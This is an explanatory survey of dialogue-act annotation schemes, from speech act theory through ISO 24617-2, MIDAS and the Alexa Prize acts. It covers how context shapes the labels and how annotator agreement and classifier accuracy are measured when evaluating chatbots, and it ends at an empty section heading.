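# Dialogue-act taxonomies for judging conversational agents, and what context adds to the labels

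## What is a dialogue act, and what makes its label depend on context?

A dialogue act is what an utterance does in a conversation, such as asking, answering, agreeing, apologising, or showing that the listener is still there. To study these acts, researchers label transcripts using a taxonomy, or scheme, which is a set of labels with definitions and rules for applying them. The labels began as a tool for describing how people talk to one another. From the early 1980s engineers used them to build programs that could converse, and since 2001 researchers have also used them to judge how well such programs do so.

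The idea comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who noted in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that people often speak to do something other than describe the world. Someone who says "I resign" to the right person has resigned. Austin distinguished uttering a meaningful sentence (the locution) from the act the speaker performs in uttering it, such as warning or promising (the illocution), and from its characteristic effect on a hearer (the perlocution). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* distinguishes the last two by whether a speaker can perform the act just by saying so. A speaker can urge a friend to shut the door by saying "I hereby urge you", but can't persuade anyone by saying "I hereby persuade you". The illocution is now usually called a "speech act". A speech act has a force and a content, which vary independently. "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and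 "The door is shut" have the same content but different forces, while "You'll be more punctual in the future" can be a prediction, a command or a threat. Austin's student John Searle later sorted speech acts into five broad classes: assertives, directives, commissives (promises and the like), expressives and declarations.

Loosely, a dialogue act is a speech act in a dialogue. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines it more strictly in *Language resource management* (2020), a standard it reviewed and confirmed in 2026. Under that definition, a dialogue act has two main components, a semantic content and a communicative function. The content is what the act is about, and the function is how understanding the act changes the hearer's beliefs, expectations and goals. For example, a hearer who takes "Do you know what time it is?" as a question comes to believe that the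 speaker does not know the time, while a hearer who takes it as a reproach for being late comes to believe that the speaker knows it very well (ISO, 2020). *A Framework for Dialogue Act Specification* (Bunt, 2005) adds that one utterance can perform several dialogue acts at once, a practical difference from speech act theory, which assumes a single act.

Annotators often record the function and leave the content out. An answer that gives the wrong opening hours is then still an answer.

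An utterance's function can also differ from its grammatical form. Suppose a gym member types "Can you move my class to Friday?" to a booking assistant, which replies "Yes, I can" and does nothing more. The reply correctly answers a yes/no question, which is the message's form, but the message functions as a request, and the assistant hasn't moved the class. In *Guidelines for using ISO standard 24617-2*, Bunt (2017) tells annotators to "think functionally, not formally" and to put themselves in the addressee's position. "Why don't you go ahead" is typically a suggestion, and "Would you like some coffee?" is most likely an offer. The indirect wording still carries some meaning, however. Bunt reads "Can you tell me what time it is?" as a request to tell the speaker the time if the addressee can. On that reading, "No, Friday is full" would have been a good reply to the gym member, unlike "Yes,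 I can" on its own.

Labelling a conversation requires first choosing a unit to label. A turn is everything one speaker says until they fall silent or someone else takes over. "Utterance" is a looser term, which many authors use for everything a speaker says within a turn. The ISO standard uses a smaller unit, the functional segment, which is the minimal stretch of behaviour that has a communicative function. *Dialogue Act Annotation with the ISO 24617-2 Standard* (Bunt, Petukhova and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a traveller who asks a clerk when the first train leaves for the airport on Sunday. The clerk begins a full sentence by repeating the traveller's wording, breaks off to say "let me see", and then finishes the sentence with the time, 6.16. This one turn contains three functional segments. The repeated words show that the clerk has understood the question, "let me see" plays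 for time, and the whole sentence, without the hesitation, is the answer. A segment can also span several turns. In another of Bunt's examples, a skier answers "Where in Colorado?" by naming four resorts in four separate turns, with the listener murmuring in between, and the four turns together form the answer.

Most evaluators of chatbots label whole utterances or turns, which is quicker. But a turn often does two things, and an evaluator who allows only one label per turn has to leave one of them out. In *AURA* (2025), a study of chatbots that run surveys, the language model GPT-4o sorted a chatbot's questions by their communicative purpose and found more than one purpose in about 65% of them. For example, "Thank you for sharing. Could you tell me more about that specific example?" both validates and probes.

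### How context enters a label

Short replies show most clearly that words alone are not enough to identify a dialogue act. *A Context-based Approach for Dialogue Act Recognition using Simple Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bothe, Weber and colleagues, 2018) discusses a telephone conversation in which one speaker says "Yeah" twice. After "You never think about that do you?" it is a yes-answer. After an opinion from the other speaker it is a backchannel, a short signal of listening that does not claim the turn. Tone of voice might distinguish the two in a recording, but not in a typed conversation. *Discourse-Wizard* (2018) reports that a classifier labelled both kinds of "Yeah" as backchannels without context, but told them apart when its input included the two preceding utterances.

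Context can also include what the speakers know about each other. Bunt's framework labels "So you're going home for Christmas" a check, a kind of question, when the speaker believes both parties take it for granted that the hearer already knows the answer. The sentence looks like a statement, and nothing in its wording shows that the speaker believes this.

The previous turn still has a special influence on the next one. In *Opening up Closings*, the sociologists Schegloff and Sacks gave the reason its standard name, the adjacency pair. An adjacency pair consists of two adjacent utterances by different speakers in a fixed order, and the type of the first limits what may properly follow it. A question calls for an answer, a greeting for a greeting, and an offer for an acceptance or a refusal. Once a speaker has recognisably produced the first part, that speaker should stop and another should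 supply the matching second part. Speakers hold each other to this norm, so people notice when a question gets no answer.

Papers on dialogue acts use "context-aware" for three different ways of using context. A context-informed label is an ordinary label that the annotator chooses after reading the surrounding turns, as with the two cases of "Yeah". A context-defined label has a definition that refers to other turns, such as "relevant answer to the question asked", so the annotator must read those turns to apply it. A link annotation adds to an unchanged label a pointer to the earlier utterance that the reply responds to. *Democratizing Chatbot Debugging* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses "context-aware" for both of the first two. Its expert annotator considered the context when choosing each label, and the resulting list includes separate labels for relevant answers and irrelevant responses.

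The border between context-informed and context-defined labels is not sharp, because even an ordinary scheme can include some context in its definitions. *Dialogue Act Modeling for Automatic Tagging and Recognition of Conversational Speech* counts "yeah" as a yes-answer only if it answers a yes/no question or a statement that serves as a question. This definition does not require the answer to be good, whereas a label such as "relevant answer" requires it at least to be on the subject.

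What an answer claims can depend on which question it is linked to. In an ISO example, someone asks "Do you know who's coming tonight?" and then "Which of the project members do you think will be there?" The other person names six people. If the list answers the first question, it implies that nobody else is expected, but if it answers the second, other guests may also be coming. The label "answer" is correct in both cases, so only the link shows which claim the speaker made. ISO calls this link a functional dependence relation, and has a separate feedback dependence relation for remarks such as "On Tuesday?" that check whether the speaker heard correctly.

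Suppose a visitor asks a library's chatbot whether the reading room is open on Sunday. The chatbot asks which branch, and the visitor types "Central". The chatbot then replies, "Yes, until five." For comparison, it could have replied, "Central is on Mill Street."

| Kind of label | "Yes, until five." | "Central is on Mill Street." |
|---|---|---|
| Utterance-only | Yes-answer or agreement; the words do not settle it | Statement |
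| Context-informed | Yes-answer | Statement |
| Context-defined | Relevant answer to the question asked | Irrelevant response |
| Label with link annotation | Yes-answer, pointing to the question about Sunday | Statement, pointing to "Central" |

An annotator who looked back only one turn would find "Central", which is not a question, and might well label "Yes, until five." as agreement, so the amount of context the annotator sees matters. For the Mill Street reply, seeing the entire conversation doesn't change the ordinary label, because the reply is a statement in any context. The context-defined label does reveal the fault, but applying it requires a judgement of relevance, and another annotator may judge differently. The link reveals the fault less directly. No answer points back to the question about Sunday, and a simple program can search a transcript for questions with no linked answer.

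### Why evaluators want the labels, and what the labels leave open

Dialogue-act labels can help a designer work out what to repair, which can't be learned from a one-to-five rating of each reply alone. Han and colleagues describe an interview chatbot that asks about hobbies. The user types "dance", and the chatbot replies, "I wish I could... but I have no feet :-)". Act labels mark the user's turn as an answer and the chatbot's turn as handling a request. From this mismatch, the designer can find the failing turn and see the likely cause, which is that the software classified an answer as a request. Han and colleagues had designers without technical training in mind, and they also argue that a simple classifier working from act labels needs less computing power than a large neural network.

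Once assigned, labels are also easy to count. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) labelled what people did when they consulted an AI assistant about the board game Connect Four, including outright requests for a solution such as "What is my best move here?" The researchers could then compare how often each act occurred among participants with different outcomes.

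The reply about having no feet would have been charming if the user had asked the chatbot to dance, even though its words and its act would have been the same. This is the central difficulty in using dialogue acts for evaluation, because an act label records what a reply does, while the quality of the reply depends on whether that was the right thing to do in that context. Speech act theory does not resolve this. Austin set out conditions under which acts go wrong. For example, someone without the authority to name a ship fails to name it, and someone who promises with no intention of keeping the promise abuses the act. But a sincere promise from a person entitled to make it is still a bad reply to "What time do you close?"

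In the human evaluation protocol of *Socio-Emotional Response Generation* (2024), judges first tag each response with its dialogue acts, choosing from four. They then separately rate whether those acts suit the context and the conversation so far. The possible ratings include acts that make no sense there, acts that are "not optimal but are viable", and acts that are coherent. The middle rating allows for the possibility that several acts may be acceptable at a given point, some better than others. A method that expects exactly one correct act at each point will mark some decent replies as failures.

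### Measuring agreement

Labels and quality ratings are both human judgements to begin with, so researchers check how far two people arrive at the same ones. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement left over after allowing for chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Bunt and colleagues report that annotators labelling acts that advance the main business of a conversation agreed 52% of the time, against 9% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of (0.52 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09), or 0.47. For acts that manage time, such as stalling, raw agreement was 91%, but 79% was expected by chance, so kappa was only 0.58.

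Ordinary kappa also counts "answer" against "confirm" as total disagreement, although a confirmation is a kind of answer. When Bunt and colleagues give partial credit for such related labels, the 0.47 rises to 0.71. An overall kappa can also be high when agreement on one label is much lower. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* uses a panel of three language models to assign the acts. On 60 utterances, the panel's kappa against one of the researchers was 0.767 overall, 0.93 for requests for a solution, and 0.56 for questions that reveal a gap in knowledge. The kappa of 0.795 in Han and colleagues measures agreement between two researchers who sorted replies into appropriate, inappropriate and neutral, so it isn't evidence that people agree on the acts.

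The simplest measure of an automatic classifier is accuracy, the share of its labels that match a reference set. Accuracy is misleadingly high when one label is common. On the telephone conversations that Bothe and colleagues used, with 42 possible labels, a program that always guessed the most common one would be right 31.5% of the time. The problem is worse when detecting inappropriate replies, if those replies are rare. For example, if 10 replies in 100 are inappropriate, a detector that never flags anything is 90% accurate.

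F1 avoids this problem by combining precision, the share of flagged replies that are bad, with recall, the share of bad replies that the detector flags. The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A detector that flags 8 of the 100 replies, 6 of them correctly, has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.67. The detector that flags nothing has an F1 of 0 for bad replies because it finds none of them. Some authors average F1 over all classes in proportion to their size, which lets the common class dominate again, so the F1 for bad replies alone is more useful.

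Correlation applies when the output is a score rather than a label. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely an automatic score rises and falls with human ratings. Researchers compute it at the turn level (single replies), the dialogue level (whole conversations) or the system level (the average for each chatbot). These figures are not interchangeable, because errors on single replies can cancel out over thousands of them. A score may therefore rank five chatbots correctly and still be of little use for finding a bad reply.

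## Which schemes have been used to label conversations with machines?

Few researchers have designed a set of dialogue-act labels specifically to judge a machine's replies. DATE was designed for this purpose in 2001, for travel-booking systems, and Han and colleagues designed a set for their interview chatbot. Most of the schemes that evaluators use were designed for other purposes, such as describing how people talk to one another, helping a program understand its users, or helping it choose what to say next. The original purpose determines which acts have a label. A scheme that finely distinguishes what users say may make almost no distinctions among the machine's replies.

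### Labels for people talking to people

Mark Core and James Allen published DAMSL (Dialogue Act Markup in Several Layers) in 1997. Yu and Yu (2019) note in *MIDAS, A Dialog Act Annotation Scheme for Open-Domain Human-Machine Spoken Conversations* that it is one of the few early schemes that do not assume a particular task. An annotator using DAMSL describes each utterance in four layers, which Nigro, Gunes and colleagues (2026) summarise in *HiBRIDGE*, a paper on robots that talk with groups. Communicative status records whether the utterance is intelligible and complete, and information level describes its content. The forward-looking function records how the utterance constrains what people will believe and do next, and the backward-looking function records how it relates to what came before.

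Suppose a traveller asks "Which platform?" and a clerk replies "Platform four." The question is forward-looking because it calls for a reply. The reply is backward-looking because it answers the question, and also forward-looking because it makes a claim the traveller can act on. A chatbot's reply can fail in only one of these directions. For example, "The station opened in 1902" works as a forward-looking statement but does not answer the question.

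Also in 1997, Dan Jurafsky, Liz Shriberg and Debra Biasca adapted DAMSL to label Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations on 70 set topics such as air pollution. The labelled part contains 1,155 five-minute conversations, which the annotators divided into 223,606 units of at most a sentence. The adapted scheme is a flat list of about 42 labels. Some describe grammar as much as function. For example, there are separate labels for yes/no questions, wh-questions and questions in the form of a statement.

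Many papers also call the Switchboard list DAMSL, including *ISO-Standard Domain-Independent Dialogue Act Tagging for Conversational Agents* (Mezza, Cervone and colleagues, 2018). The shared name is confusing because DAMSL lets an utterance have several functions, while the Switchboard list in practice allows only one. The Switchboard manual permits double labels, but Yu and Yu found only four utterances in the corpus that have them. Mezza and colleagues object that, with only one label, an annotator cannot record a "no" that also signals a failure to understand.

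How much context do the Switchboard labels leave out? A project to translate them into ISO labels gives a rough idea. Bunt and colleagues report that about 84% of the units could go straight across. Another 5.7% had one of six Switchboard labels that each correspond to several ISO labels. "Agree/Accept" is an example. After an offer it becomes Accept Offer, and after a request it becomes Accept Request. The label of the preceding unit settled about 30% of these cases, and people labelled the others by hand. (The remaining 10% of the corpus consisted of things like non-verbal sounds and quoted material, which have no ISO function.)

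Switchboard has a bigger drawback for anyone studying chatbots: people rarely give orders in casual phone conversations. After the conversion, the corpus contained just 278 requests. People often give machines orders, and Yu and Yu offer "dim the light" as a typical one. When they trained a classifier on Switchboard and tested it on people talking to a dialogue system, it chose the right label only 47% of the time.

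That result has more to do with the training data than with the labels, which human annotators can apply to chatbot conversations quite consistently. In *Contextual Dialogue Act Classification for Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (2020), two annotators used them to label 200 conversations between Alexa users and a chatbot, with a kappa of 0.755. Four of the 42 labels (Agree/Accept, Reject, Conventional Opening and Statement-Opinion) covered 68% of what the users said, and Reject alone made up almost 16%. In the telephone corpus, disagreements, refusals and negative answers together make up less than 1% of the units, counted by their ISO labels. The Alexa users spent much of their time accepting or rejecting what the chatbot proposed, and most of the labels were rarely used.

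### ISO 24617-2 and its ancestor, DIT++

Harry Bunt kept the separate layers of labels that the Switchboard team had merged into one. His Dynamic Interpretation Theory grew into DIT++, a scheme with 88 communicative functions in ten dimensions. According to ISO, it was meant from the start both to describe natural human dialogue and to provide a basis for designing parts of dialogue systems. The fifth version of DIT++ became ISO 24617-2 in 2012. The standard kept nine dimensions and 56 functions. Much of the reduction came from replacing 29 feedback functions with five, which annotators apply more reliably.

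A dimension is a kind of activity in a conversation. One dimension is getting the task done, and the rest concern the conversation itself. The 2020 revision added two, bringing the total to eleven. The examples below involve an imaginary customer and ticket seller.

| Dimension | What the act deals with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The activity that motivates the conversation | "Two seats for Friday, please." |
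| Auto-Feedback | Whether the speaker has heard and understood | "Sorry, which day?" |
| Allo-Feedback | Whether the addressee has heard and understood | "No, I said Friday." |
| Turn Management | Who gets to speak | "Go ahead." |
| Time Management | Gaining time | "Let me see..." |
| Discourse Structuring | Opening the conversation or moving between topics | "Now, about the seats." |
| Own Communication Management | Correcting one's own words | "Thursday, I mean Friday." |
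| Partner Communication Management | Correcting or completing the other's words | "Booking reference?", when the other person is searching for the term |
| Social Obligations Management | Greeting, thanking, apologising | "Thank you." |
| Contact Management (2020) | Whether the other person is there | "Are you still there?" |
| Task Management (2020) | How to go about the task | "Do I pay first or choose seats first?" |

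Some functions, such as Stalling in Time Management, belong to a single dimension. General-purpose functions such as Question, Inform, Request and Offer can occur in any dimension, so "You misunderstood me" is an Inform in the Allo-Feedback dimension. A segment can have functions in several dimensions at once, but at most one in each. In an example from Bunt and colleagues, Anne asks Henry to take the meeting through some slides, and Henry says, "Ehm... sure, just ordering my notes." Henry has accepted the turn, stalled, accepted the request, and explained the short delay.

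The annotator finds a general-purpose function by working down a tree. The annotator first decides whether the speaker is exchanging information or discussing an action and, if it is information, whether the speaker is seeking or providing it. Each step down adds a condition, and the annotator stops at the last label whose conditions hold. An Inform makes some information known. It is also an Answer if the speaker believes the addressee wants that information, and a Confirm if the addressee already suspected it was true.

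ISO definitions require more context than the Switchboard ones. Bunt lists 21 functions that are by nature responses to an earlier act, including Answer, Correction, Decline Offer and Accept Apology. Annotators can also record which earlier act is being responded to, separately from the label. None of these definitions requires a good response. For an Answer, the speaker only has to assume that the information is correct.

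References to what a speaker believes or assumes are awkward when the speaker is a chatbot, though the standard's definition of a participant includes artificial agents. It also helps to follow Bunt's advice and interpret an utterance as its addressee would. An annotator can then ask what a user would take the chatbot to be doing, without deciding whether the chatbot believes anything.

DBOX, a set of 338 quiz-game dialogues, provides the best evidence on how consistently people apply the ISO functions to something like a conversation with a computer. The player asks questions to guess the name of a famous person, and a hidden human plays the part of the computer. Bunt and colleagues report kappas between two trained annotators of 0.81 for task functions, 0.64 for turn management, 0.55 for discourse structuring and 1.00 for social obligations. The project had to add two dimensions to the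 2012 scheme, Task Management for remarks about the rules of the game and Contact Management for checks that the other party was still there. ISO adopted the same two dimensions in 2020.

In 2018 the only public collection of dialogues labelled by hand with the ISO scheme was the DialogBank. It had 15 English dialogues containing 1,596 acts, which Mezza and colleagues judged too few to train a classifier. Yu and Yu attribute the shortage of labelled data to the scheme's complexity and a lack of clear guidance on how to use context.

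Mezza and colleagues simplified the standard to build a classifier for their entry in the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for conversational chatbots. They kept only the Task, Social Obligations and Feedback dimensions, and merged many of the finer functions. For example, promises, offers and acceptances of requests all became Commissives, and answers became Informs. They did this because they built their training set by converting five older collections, some of which had labelled answers as plain statements, so a separate Answer label would have been full of errors.

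Three annotators applied the reduced scheme to user turns from the Alexa Prize with a kappa of 0.82. The scheme may be enough for a system that has to distinguish users' questions, statements and commands. It is much less useful for evaluation, because an evaluator can't use the labels to check whether a chatbot answered a question if answers and other statements have the same label.

### The Alexa Prize acts

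Amazon launched the Alexa Prize in 2016. University teams build "socialbots", and anyone in the United States with an Alexa device can ask to chat with one and then rate it. *Contextual Topic Modeling For Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Goel and colleagues, 2018) describes a set of 14 dialogue acts that Amazon researchers made ahead of the 2018 round. They had annotators label more than 100,000 user and chatbot utterances from the 2017 competition to help a program identify the topic of conversation. Amazon also gave the competing teams a toolkit that included a ready-made act classifier, according to *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Pan and colleagues, 2018).

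The labels are broad and easy to explain. Separate labels cover requesting information, giving information, requesting opinions and giving opinions. Others cover general chat, clarification, changes of topic, instructions from the user, responses to instructions, and expressions of frustration such as "Who asked you to tell me anything". Each utterance gets one label, usually MultipleGoals if it does several things at once. Yu and Yu complain that MultipleGoals gives a chatbot very little guidance on what to do next.

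Annotators labelled each utterance with the available context in view, so the same words could receive different labels in different places. They agreed on 70% of the acts, with a kappa of only 0.41. In the paper's examples, a user's "Yes" is labelled as an expression of opinion when the chatbot has asked whether they would like to know about sports, but as a request for information when it has asked whether they would like to talk about Gucci. It is hard to see what in the context justifies the difference, which may explain why agreement was low.

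In this study, annotators labelled the chatbots' replies with dialogue acts, but the researchers did not use these labels to measure quality. A separate group of annotators answered four yes/no questions about each reply: whether it was comprehensible, relevant and interesting, and whether they wanted to continue the conversation. The researchers added the first two answers to get a coherence score and the last two to get an engagement score, each from 0 to 2. The replies averaged 1.21 for coherence and 0.81 for engagement.

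### MIDAS

Yu and Yu thought the Switchboard labels and Amazon's 14 acts were both poorly suited to interpreting what users say to a chatbot. They designed MIDAS, the Machine Interaction Dialog Act Scheme, around conversations with Gunrock, the socialbot that won the 2018 Alexa Prize. Two annotators labelled 468 of these conversations, which contained about 24,000 segments, 12,900 of them from users.

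MIDAS has 23 labels in a tree. One branch covers the content of the conversation, and the other covers things like greetings, apologies, hesitations and unfinished sentences. The content branch separates initiative acts, in which the speaker proposes something new, from responsive acts, which continue the current exchange. Questions and commands are initiative, while opinions, statements and answers are responsive. Yu and Yu put this distinction high in the tree because a chatbot has to notice when its user proposes a topic and then follow it.

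Several MIDAS labels exist only because one of the speakers is a machine. "Show me a picture" is an invalid command if the chatbot can't do so, and the chatbot needs to handle such commands separately. The ISO scheme separates or qualifies direct requests, indirect requests and suggestions, but MIDAS labels them all as task commands because the chatbot should comply with any of them. Conversely, MIDAS distinguishes an abandoned sentence, such as "I think", from nonsense produced by faulty speech recognition. The chatbot could ask the user to repeat either one, but "take your time" makes sense only after an abandoned sentence.

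A segment can have up to two labels, and about 14% of the user segments have two. When the chatbot asks which books they have read lately, one user may say "i haven't read any" and another "i don't want to talk about books". Both answers are negative, but the second also tells the chatbot to change the subject. If more than two labels apply, the annotator keeps the two that are most useful for planning the next reply, giving answers and commands priority over opinions, statements and questions.

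The annotator uses context to interpret a reply before choosing a label. If the user answers "have you read any book recently" with "the great gatsby", the annotator mentally completes the reply as "i read the great gatsby recently" and labels that. In an example from the Stanford team that later adopted MIDAS, "tiger king" is an opinion if the chatbot asked for the best show, and a statement if it asked for the last show the user watched. In the terms used earlier, most MIDAS labels are context-informed. A few, such as the label for comments on what the other party has just said, are close to context-defined.

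The reported kappa of 0.94 is remarkably high. It comes from 1,185 segments that both annotators labelled before dividing up the rest. The paper does not explain how the calculation treated segments where they agreed on one label but not the other. It also gives no separate figures for individual labels, some of which are very rare. Only six user segments have "apology response" as their sole label, so the overall figure is almost no evidence of how reliable that label is.

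Yu and Yu explicitly present MIDAS as a scheme for understanding users. Annotators labelled the chatbot's segments too, but the classifier learned to label only the users' segments, with the chatbot's as context. The label set also prioritises users. The table that converts Switchboard labels to MIDAS puts everything under "Offers, Options, Commits" into "other", although chatbots often make offers and promises, and an evaluator would want to know whether they keep them.

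One label, "complaint", bears directly on the quality of replies. It marks a user's objection to what the other party has said, such as "you didn't answer my question", and 239 user segments have this label alone. Complaints are useful evidence of bad replies, but only of those that a user noticed and bothered to object to.

### How later teams changed MIDAS

Stanford's entry in the 2019 Alexa Prize, Chirpy Cardinal, used MIDAS to interpret what users said. Paranjape, See and colleagues (2020) report in *Neural Generation Meets Real People* that they dropped some labels and added others to suit their bot. The bot's response modules each handled a particular kind of conversation, and many of them used the act label to decide which reply to give.

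They also changed how they identified questions. At first they used the act classifier's question labels, but the classifier seemed to give too much weight to the chatbot's preceding turn. Users often ask something out of the blue, so the preceding turn is a poor guide to whether the next one will be a question. The team therefore trained a separate classifier to detect questions from the user's words alone, and it reached an F1 of 0.92. The same label set can evidently contain some acts that need context and others that are easier to recognise without it.

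The Stanford team also found that a scheme can transfer to a new chatbot more easily than a classifier can. Their classifier had an F1 of 0.78 on the MIDAS test data, which came from Gunrock, but only 0.53 on 602 examples from their own bot. They suspected that the two bots talked differently. Adding tens of thousands of examples labelled by the classifier itself raised the score only to 0.54, while adding 2,407 hand-labelled examples raised it to 0.81. An off-the-shelf act classifier will probably show a similar drop when used to evaluate a different chatbot, and measuring that drop requires some hand-labelled examples.

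Nigro and colleagues' software, HiBRIDGE, decides what a robot should say when it is talking with two or three people at once, and whether to address one person or everybody. They took the content branch of MIDAS, kept its division into initiative and responsive acts, and reduced the labels within those two groups to five. The initiative acts are Question and Statement, and the responsive acts are Acknowledgement, Follow-up and Answer.

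Each change was based on the data, which consisted of three collections of robot conversations with about 3,800 turns in total. The conversations were recorded in a shopping mall, in a memory clinic and during a negotiation game.

- Commands disappeared, because they were not typical of these settings.
- Statement took their place among the initiative acts, following DAMSL. A robot in a mall needs some way to start a conversation without asking a question, for example "I see you have bags with you."
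- Question now also covers offers, which come from DAMSL, and small talk such as "How are you?"
- Opinions and factual remarks made in response became a single Acknowledgement label, since both show that the speaker has understood.
- Follow-up is for questions that continue an existing topic, such as "Is that your final answer?" Both people and robots in the recordings often asked them.

The scheme has few labels partly because there was little data, and a program cannot learn an act that hardly ever occurs. It describes the robot's own behaviour much better than MIDAS does, but it is meant for selecting the robot's next act. There is no figure for agreement between annotators because one researcher added all the act labels that the collections lacked.

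### Acts that keep or switch the context

Xu, Wu and Wu (2018), in *Towards Explainable and Controllable Open Domain Dialogue Generation with Dialogue Acts*, went furthest in building context into the labels. They merged most of the Switchboard acts into statements, questions and answers, then split each by whether it keeps to the current context or switches to a new one. A seventh label covers greetings, thanks and the like, and each utterance gets one of the seven.

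In this scheme, if the question is "When are you going to Tokyo?", the answer "this summer" maintains the context. The answer "I don't know because I have to get an A+ in my math exam" switches it, because it responds to the question but also introduces a new subject. Both labels are defined by context, unlike most of Switchboard's labels.

Three native speakers labelled 500 conversations between people on Baidu Tieba, a Chinese discussion forum. Their agreement was 0.45, measured with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. One difficulty is deciding where a context ends. In the paper's sample dialogue, two people are discussing the sunset at the Great Wall when one remarks that it was very crowded on their last visit. The annotator labelled this a switch, but another reader could reasonably disagree, since both speakers are still talking about the Great Wall.

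About 19% of the utterances switched context, and 78% of the conversations contained at least one switch. Xu and colleagues conclude that people change the subject to keep a conversation going, citing an average of 8.4 turns in conversations with a switch and 7 in those without. That comparison is weak evidence, because longer conversations offer more opportunities to switch. Even so, switches are common enough that an evaluator should not treat every change of subject as a mistake.

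The purpose was again to produce replies. One part of the system chose an act, and another wrote a reply to match. Xu and colleagues asked three people to rate the replies from 0 to 2, where 0 meant that a reply was irrelevant, made no sense or was ungrammatical. The scale does not mention the seven acts, so a reply that switched context could earn a 2 if it was relevant, natural and interesting.

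### One conversation under three schemes

A hypothetical conversation makes the differences easier to see. A chatbot runs on a smart speaker that isn't connected to the room's lights. It asks its user what film they saw last, and the user says *The Lighthouse*. The chatbot offers to talk about the director. The user declines and asks it to dim the lights. The chatbot promises to do so. The conversation has five turns, but the table has six rows because the user's second turn contains two acts.

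| Words | Switchboard | ISO 24617-2 (Task dimension) | MIDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What film did you see last?" | Wh-Question | Set Question | Factual question |
| "the lighthouse" | Statement, non-opinion | Answer | Statement, non-opinion |
| "Shall I tell you about its director?" | Yes-No-Question | Offer | Yes/no question |
| "no" | No answer | Decline Offer | Negative answer + task command |
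| "can you dim the lights" | Action-directive | Request (conditional) | Invalid command + yes/no question |
| "I'll dim them now." | Offers, Options, Commits | Accept Request | Other |

"The lighthouse" is an Answer only in the ISO column. The answer labels in the other two schemes mainly cover replies that mean yes, no or something in between, so a film title counts as a statement. An evaluator who used either scheme's answer labels to find unanswered questions would wrongly conclude that the user had ignored the chatbot.

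The offer about the director looks like a yes/no question, and two of the schemes allow an annotator to label it as one. Switchboard also has a label for offers, which a different annotator might have used. ISO's label depends on what the chatbot is trying to do, so the user's "no" is a refusal. MIDAS reaches a similar result by adding a task command to the "no", because turning down a topic amounts to telling the chatbot to move on.

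The last reply is the bad one because the chatbot cannot dim anything, but no label in its row shows this. "Accept Request" is the correct ISO label whether or not the chatbot can do what it promises, and MIDAS has no specific label for a promise. However, the MIDAS label in the row above marks the user's command as invalid. An evaluator who used MIDAS for the user and ISO for the chatbot could search a whole set of transcripts for invalid commands followed by an acceptance. To apply the MIDAS label, the annotator would need to know what the chatbot can do, which is not in the transcript.

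### The schemes compared

Schemes with fewer labels did not always have higher reported agreement between annotators, although Yu and Yu say of Amazon's acts that a shorter list is easier to apply consistently. Kappa was 0.45 for seven labels, 0.41 for 14, 0.94 for 23 and 0.755 for about 42. These figures cannot rank the schemes, because the studies differed in their data, their annotators and how they divided up the utterances. They do fit the view of Bunt and colleagues that reliability depends less on the number of labels than on how clear the labels, definitions and instructions are. The two schemes with the lowest figures have especially vague boundaries, such as where "general chat" stops or a new context begins, which probably helps explain their low agreement.

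| Scheme | Data | Labels | Several per utterance? | Kappa | Context in the definitions | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAMSL (1997) | Dialogue in general | Functions in four layers | Yes | – | One layer looks back at earlier talk | Describing dialogue |
| Switchboard labels (1997) | Telephone conversations | About 42 | Almost never | 0.755 on chatbot talk | Some, mainly for answers and acceptances | Describing dialogue |
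| DIT++ (2009) | Dialogue in general | 88 | Yes, across dimensions | 0.21 to 1.00 by dimension, on Dutch dialogues | Many functions respond to earlier acts | Describing dialogue and designing systems |
| ISO 24617-2 (2012, revised 2020) | Dialogue in general | 56 in the 2012 edition | Yes, one per dimension | 0.55 to 1.00 by dimension, on quiz games | 21 functions respond to earlier acts | Describing dialogue and designing systems |
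| Reduced ISO scheme of Mezza and colleagues (2018) | Five older collections, tested on Alexa Prize talk | A small subset of ISO | No | 0.81 and 0.82 | Little, by design | Understanding users |
| Alexa Prize acts (2018) | Alexa Prize talk | 14 | No, but there is a label for multiple goals | 0.41 | Annotators use all available context | Tracking topics and understanding users |
| MIDAS (2019) | Alexa Prize talk | 23 | Up to two | 0.94 | Annotators complete short replies from earlier turns | Understanding users |
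| HiBRIDGE (2026) | Robots talking with groups | 5, plus the addressee | No | None, as one person labelled | Initiative or responsive | Choosing the robot's next act |
| Xu and colleagues (2018) | Chinese forum conversations | 7 | No | 0.45 | Six of the seven depend on the current context | Choosing and writing replies |

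## How much does context change the labels that people and trained classifiers choose?

In the telephone conversation discussed earlier, "Yeah" is a yes-answer after a question and a backchannel after an opinion. The network in *Discourse-Wizard* that received one utterance at a time had the same input in both cases, so it labelled both as backchannels, with a confidence of 0.69. More training could not make such a network get both right. The network with context chose the correct label each time, with confidences of 0.69 and 0.73. It also correctly labelled "You never think about that do you?" as a question, which the network without context had labelled an opinion.

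Even with context, the network did not always match the annotators. Earlier in the conversation, one speaker says that going into space is a very complex situation, and the other replies "Oh, yeah". Bothe and colleagues report that the annotators labeled this reply as agreement, but the network with context labeled it as a backchannel. After an opinion, a listener may be agreeing or only showing attention, and the two can look the same in a transcript.

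Comparisons like this one do not directly measure how many labels change with context. Switchboard's annotators looked at the preceding utterances when they chose their labels, while most early classifiers worked on single utterances, a mismatch that Bothe and colleagues criticise. *MIDAS* has a similar mismatch because its annotators mentally complete short replies that stay incomplete in the transcript, so a classifier has to work out the missing part. Any improvement from adding context means that the classifier is better at reproducing labels that people chose in context. The size of the improvement depends partly on the labels and partly on how well the classifier uses the context.

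### Gains in overall accuracy

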